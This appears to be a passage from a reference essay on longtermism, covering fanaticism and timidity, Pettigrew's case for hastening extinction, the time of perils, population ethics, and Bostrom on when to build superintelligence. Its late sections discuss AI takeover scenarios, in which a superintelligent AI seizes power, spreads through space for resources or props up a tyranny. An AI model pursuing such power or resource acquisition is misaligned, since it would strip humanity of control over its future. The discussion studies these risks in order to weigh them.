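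Beckstead and Thomas refer readers to Temkin for a full discussion of non-transitivity. They acknowledge that someone could read their paper as an argument for it, but they are not inclined to accept it. Greaves and MacAskill use the paper's result as their main reason for thinking that a theory without fanaticism may have drawbacks too serious to accept.

Temkin's verdict on Asteroid Deflector does not by itself force him to choose among the three. He could think that 36,000 billion units are too few at those odds but that some far larger payoff would be enough. If he thinks no payoff would be enough, he must accept timidity or give up transitivity. But the trilemma concerns which prospects are better, not what people should do, so Temkin could grant that the deflector is the better prospect and still hold that we ought to help the poor. That would fit his book's theme that there is much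 more to being good than doing the most expected good. It would challenge Greaves and MacAskill's claim about what we ought to do, but not their claim about value.

### The price of timidity

The capped model leads to timidity if we combine it with expected value. Once a payoff is close to the cap, making it a trillion times larger adds almost no value, so the increase cannot make up for even a slight drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that an expected value theory is timid exactly when it puts an upper limit on value.

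The consequences are hard to accept when other people's lives are at stake. Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, changes the devil's offer so that each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the one before. A person might turn down extra centuries of life for themselves, but it is much harder to justify refusing to save ten times as many people because the odds are 0.1% worse.

Beckstead and Thomas add a case in which a mechanism has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000, but in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. This seems a clear improvement, and so does a further change that raises the 10,000 to 100,000 but lowers the 999 to 998 in that same 1% of cases. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 9.9% and otherwise nobody. If each change is an improvement, then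 by transitivity the final mechanism is better than the original, but a timid theory must reject some series of this kind.

An upper limit on total value also makes the value of helping people depend on events far away. If wonderful civilisations once flourished in distant galaxies, the universe may already be near its cap, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add only trivial value. This is awkward for anyone who adopts the capped model to protect Poverty Elimination, because the limit that reduces the value of the golden future could also reduce the value of helping the poor.

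Timid theories can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the cap, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. On a timid theory, the government might therefore do better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely event that the conspiracy theory is true.

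Another way to avoid recklessness is to leave value unlimited and ignore very small probabilities. But any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten more years of happy life may be likely even though each exact way of spending them is unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by giving almost no weight to the best and worst extremes of a gamble. Their version, however, implies that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance of creating one if the first probability is just below the threshold for discounting and the second is just above it.

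Recklessness has its own problems, most of which involve infinity. Someone who will accept any tiny probability of a large enough finite gain should also accept the same probability of an infinite one, so they will give up any finite good for the smallest chance of eternal life. Reckless theories also imply that a version of the St Petersburg gamble, in which ever larger prizes have ever smaller probabilities, is better than every prize it could yield. Beckstead and Thomas do not say which of the three options is right. Their argument makes it much harder to treat Temkin's verdict as common sense with no implausible consequences, but a longtermist who relies on very small probabilities has to accept implausible consequences too.

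### When risk aversion favours extinction

Greaves and MacAskill claim that their conclusion survives risk aversion. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that it may not, because a long future could also be terrible. In Pettigrew's model, the best future has ten billion people living superbly for a billion years. It is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The worst has the same number of people in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. It is worth −10¹⁹ units and has a probability of 1 in ten million.

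A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises it by the same amount. Making survival more likely raises the chances of the good and bad futures by the same proportion. Since the best future is a hundred times more likely than the worst, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value.

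Pettigrew then applies a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. In his example, he raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to a power of about 1.5, which represents moderate caution. Someone this cautious would be roughly indifferent between a guarantee of seeing 35 new species of bird and a 50% chance of seeing 100. Yet the weight on the best future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the worst rises by half, to about 1 in 7 million. Extending humanity's future then looks like a bad bet, so the theory recommends the Quiet End Foundation.

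Pettigrew thinks this could apply even to people who are not cautious themselves. Suppose a climber is leading seven others on a rope. Three of the eight would turn back, while five would risk serious injury to reach the summit. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because decisions that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. A donor who gambles with everyone's future may be in the same position as the leader.

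If the miserable future were ten times less likely, the same donor should instead support the Happy Future Fund. The recommendation also depends on the fund making good and bad futures more likely in the same proportion. A programme that specifically prevented the miserable future would appeal more to cautious donors than to others. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject the longtermist's view of value, or consequentialism, rather than hasten extinction, and remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw. This kind of caution doesn't prevent recklessness either. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it still gives some weight to every positive probability, so a large enough prize will justify a gamble, however unlikely it is to succeed, unless value has an upper limit.

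### Will later risks fall?

Temkin's golden future also includes the large factual assumption that if humanity gets through the next 200 years, it will learn to foresee and avoid later existential risks, and will then probably last for 500 million years. This is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* is poorly supported.

Thorstad starts from a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, whatever the value of *r*. When the risk is higher, the same percentage cut is more likely to save humanity, but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only as much as one extra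 century of human life.

A time of perils changes this only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds an expected 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last fifty.

The same reasoning can reverse the result of Temkin's example. If the risk stayed at 20% per century after the first 200 years, humanity could expect about four more centuries, and Asteroid Deflector would be worth about 32 million units, compared with 825 billion for Poverty Elimination. The two would be equal only if humanity could expect roughly ten million more years, which requires a constant risk of about 1 in 100,000 per century. A donor who expects high risks to continue can therefore choose Poverty Elimination without sharing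 any of Temkin's doubts about expected value.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect risk to fall. Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how greater wisdom would cut risk to a tiny fraction of its present level. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who worry about existential risk mostly blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because the same methods could push one towards Earth.

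In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the remaining risks. If risk would fall this way, the value of surviving any other danger this century depends heavily on whether that system is safe.

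## People who may never exist, and how AI risk differs from extinction

Most of the people counted in longtermist calculations do not exist yet, and never will if humanity dies out. Whether their absence would be a loss is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. Person-affecting views suggest that their absence would not be a loss.

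### The non-identity problem

In the interview with Then Do Better, Temkin used "no harm, no foul" to describe the common assumption that an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been. This works well enough for family and neighbours, but it fails for later generations because our choices affect who will exist. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After a few generations, two different policies would have produced entirely different populations.

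Temkin imagines that one policy leads to future people with decent lives, at well-being level 200, and another leads to different people at level 500. The people at level 200 are glad to be alive and would not have existed under the second policy, so choosing the first policy harms none of them. Yet it seems clearly the worse choice. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, Johansson (2018) describes the same problem for a single act that creates a child with low but positive well-being instead of a much happier child. Johansson criticises both the reply that the act harms the actual child and the reply that it harms the child who never exists.

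Temkin credits Parfit with distinguishing narrow and wide person-affecting views. On a narrow view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people. On a wide view, an outcome can be worse because the people in it are less well off than the people in the alternative, even if they are not the same people. In Temkin's example, there is nothing wrong with a well-being level of 200 on the narrow view, but it is worse than a level of 500 on the wide view.

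### Three populations

Narrow views also lead back to intransitivity, as three outcomes based on Parfit's "mere addition paradox" illustrate. Temkin has used this paradox against transitivity since the 1980s.

| Outcome | First billion people | Second billion people | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 100 billion |
| A+ | 100 | 50 | 150 billion |
| B | 80 | 80 | 160 billion |

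On the narrow view, A+ is not worse than A, because the first billion people are just as well off and the second billion have lives worth living. B is better than A+, because the same two billion people exist in both and the second billion gain more than the first billion lose. But B is worse than A. The first billion drop from 100 to 80, and the second billion do not make up for this, since they would not have missed anything if they had never existed.

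If "better than" were transitive, these judgments could not all be true. A is better than B, and B is better than A+, so A would have to be better than A+. They conflict because the narrow view treats value as essentially comparative. The second billion's well-being counts in B's favour when the alternative is A+, where they would be worse off, but not when the alternative is A, where they would not exist. The total view avoids the conflict by ranking B first, then A+, then A.

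Temkin thinks that effects on particular people matter, but that it also matters who will be alive later and whether anyone will be. He told Then Do Better that "no harm, no foul" leaves out a whole domain of moral philosophy. He credits Parfit with exposing this omission, and says that much of his own work argues that "we have a moral obligation to pay attention to the future".

### The shortfall view

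One way to combine these concerns is the "shortfall complaints" view, which Shlomi Segall attributes to Temkin and Michael Otsuka. In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off...* (2018), Otsuka argues that it matters both whether a person could have been better off and how good the distribution is overall, whoever the people in it are. In *To be (disadvantaged) or not to be* (2024), Segall describes the view as adding up the well-being of future people and subtracting a complaint for each person who is worse off than they could have been. Complaints from necessary persons, those who will exist whatever we choose, count for more.

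In a choice between A and B, the first billion people are necessary persons, and each has a shortfall of 20 in B. B's total of 160 billion therefore drops by 20 billion times the weight given to their complaints. B is worse than A only if that weight is more than three.

The view does little to reduce the importance of preventing extinction. Suppose that preventing it deprived each of the eight billion people alive today of as much well-being as their whole life contains, and that each loss counted a thousand times over. The weighted loss would be equivalent to 8 × 10¹² lives, less than a tenth of the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Temkin would have to rely on his other doubts to resist the longtermist conclusion.

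Segall presented an alternative at the Global Priorities Institute's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2023). It replaces complaints about what a person could have had with complaints about being worse off than other people, and counts only the complaints of necessary persons. Everyone in B is at level 80, so the first billion would have no such complaint, even though they could have been at 100. The view also adds up well-being with extra weight for the worse off, so it too can treat the loss of a vast, happy population as very bad.

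### Can neutrality avoid longtermism?

A simpler response to longtermism is to say that adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Katie Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that this does not provide the escape that critics hope for. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, uses very small populations to show why:

- D has two people, at levels 3 and 4.
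- E has the same two people at the same levels, plus a third at level 1.
- F has all three people at level 3.

Neutrality implies that E is neither better nor worse than D. F is better than E because it has more total welfare and more equality. If D were better than F, it would also have to be better than E, which neutrality rules out. So F is not worse than D, even though the second person's welfare falls from 4 to 3 and only a third person's existence offsets that loss. The philosopher John Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because added lives can cancel out losses to people who exist anyway.

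Additional lives can also cancel out gains. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that longtermists see a much bigger gap between the death of 99% of humanity and extinction than between world peace and the death of 99%. Steele agrees that neutrality removes the large gap between 99% dying and extinction. But neutrality also makes world peace and extinction plausibly incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The huge gain to people already alive no longer makes peace the better outcome, because peace also brings many additional lives.

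D, E and F have the same structure as A, A+ and B. Steele's argument relies on transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity, as Temkin does, could accept neutrality and still say that F is worse than D. Giving up transitivity would help a critic of longtermism here, because added lives would no longer cancel out losses to existing people.

Steele returns to the subject in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter of the 2025 volume edited by Greaves and colleagues. The conclusion of the 2022 argument is that critics should concentrate on whether people face choices in which small sacrifices now would bring enormous benefits later. Wilkinson reaches a similar conclusion in *How to neglect the long term*, a Global Priorities Institute paper, arguing that rejecting longtermism regardless of the facts has severe theoretical drawbacks and that disputing the facts is more promising.

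### Cockroaches and life on other planets

Temkin raised two further objections in the interview with Then Do Better. The first is that a concern for total happiness gives no reason to favour humans. It would be much cheaper, he said, to genetically modify cockroaches to feel more pleasure and send billions of them across the universe. If that seems absurd, perhaps we value art and other achievements that no amount of simple pleasure could equal, in which case the value of the future does not come from adding up happiness.

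Greaves and MacAskill are less focused on humans than this suggests. They use "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including digital minds. Counting these minds makes their estimate for a civilisation that fills the Milky Way a billion times larger. Temkin could still ask why simpler creatures, such as modified cockroaches, should not fill the future instead. That is a good question for someone who cares only about total happiness, but it does not make human survival less important, since humans would have to modify the cockroaches and build the spaceships.

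Temkin's second objection is that life probably exists elsewhere already, and that it will evolve again if humanity disappears. We may therefore add little to the good in the universe. Greaves and MacAskill think humanity would almost certainly not evolve twice, but this only partly answers the objection, because Temkin is talking about any beings with good lives, not just humans.

A better answer is that under additive aggregation, happy beings in another galaxy do not make the loss of happy beings here any smaller. If they did, they would also make helping the poor less important. Other beings would reduce the loss only if they took our place. Even a 90% chance that they would, with lives as good as ours would have been, would reduce the expected loss from extinction only by a factor of ten. A hostile AI that spread through space might also take resources that other beings would have used.

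### Why an AI takeover may be different

Extinction would leave nobody behind. *'Longtermism'* (Steele, 2022) mentions AI-backed tyranny as one of the longtermist worries. People would still exist under such a tyranny, but their lives could be much worse.

Greaves and MacAskill use this difference to argue that the case for AI safety does not depend on the total view. A superintelligent AI that seized power might settle other star systems to get more resources, and a large workforce would help it achieve almost any goal. A dictator who used AI to stay in power might want many human followers. If the future population will be vast either way, work on AI safety affects how well those people live, which matters on most theories of population ethics. The argument also holds if the future is likely to be bad on the whole, because improving life under a lasting regime would still do good, even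 though preventing extinction might do harm.

Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live at level 80 if AI is safe, and 10¹⁴ different people will live at level 20 if there is a takeover. On a wide person-affecting view, we can match each person in one future with someone in the other and count a loss of 60 for every pair. If the populations differ in size, we typically match the smaller one with part of the larger.

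A narrow view cannot do this. Once the regime has lasted a few centuries, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. Its subjects are at level 20, so their lives are worth living, and the takeover has not made them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill define narrow views more strictly, as treating any two outcomes with different populations as incomparable, and reject them as implausible for that reason. Temkin would presumably agree that a narrow view is not enough here, since the case closely resembles his own comparison of levels 200 and 500. A committed defender of the narrow view will not be persuaded, but has to accept that any future tyranny is harmless to its distant subjects as long as their lives are at least barely worth living.

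If people living under an AI regime were so miserable that they would be better off never existing, the takeover would be bad even on many views that are neutral about adding happy people. If the AI killed everyone and its machines were not conscious, nobody would be left whose life could go better or worse, so on a person-affecting view the takeover would be the same as extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they do not estimate how many of these would leave a large population. If only a tenth of them did, and extinction itself were given no weight, the restricted estimate of 100 lives per $100 would fall to ten, which is still 400 times the figure for bednets. So on a wide view, the AI case would still be very strong even without most of its estimated benefit, provided that one accepts their other assumptions.

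### Counting only people alive today

A donor with a narrow view can still ask how much AI safety does for people who already exist. This reference's own calculation uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes, but counts only the eight billion people alive today and supposes that a catastrophe would kill all of them. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, each $100 reduces it by 10⁻¹², which saves 0.008 lives in expectation.

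| Risk of AI catastrophe this century | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 0.08 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 0.4 | $250 |
| Bednets, for comparison | 0.025 | $4,000 |

AI safety is about a third as cost-effective as bednets at the lowest risk, and about three times as cost-effective at 1%. They are equally cost-effective at a risk of roughly 0.3%. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour bednets. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average person alive today has 40 left, the break-even risk rises to almost 0.5%. It rises further if the catastrophe comes late in the century, when many people alive today will already have died.

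AI safety may still do better, but by a modest factor that depends on the risk estimate and on the untested assumption about what $1 billion can achieve. Each $100 also raises each person's chance of survival by only one in a trillion. Curran thinks claims this weak cannot compete with a dying patient's.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Concern for people alive today can also be a reason to build advanced AI quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might find cures for disease and ageing.

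In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, their risk of death stays the same as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

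The 97% figure depends on the kind of exchange that Temkin questions. If launching carries a 96% risk of immediate death, each person has a 4% chance of 1,400 years, or 56 years in expectation. Many people would rather keep their ordinary 40 years. Bostrom also models additional years as gradually losing value, and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

Bostrom's other models let safety research reduce the danger of a launch while it is delayed. The best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. It is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Valuing later years less tends to lengthen the best delay, while a better life after the launch shortens it. In many cases, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly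 before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves out future generations and the moral status of digital minds, and he warns in a preface that other important factors would affect the best timing. Counting future generations could reverse his advice. His 2003 work showed that if they count in full, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces existential risk. Safety research that does not slow development is attractive whether or not future generations count, but the case for a pause of many decades depends heavily on counting them.
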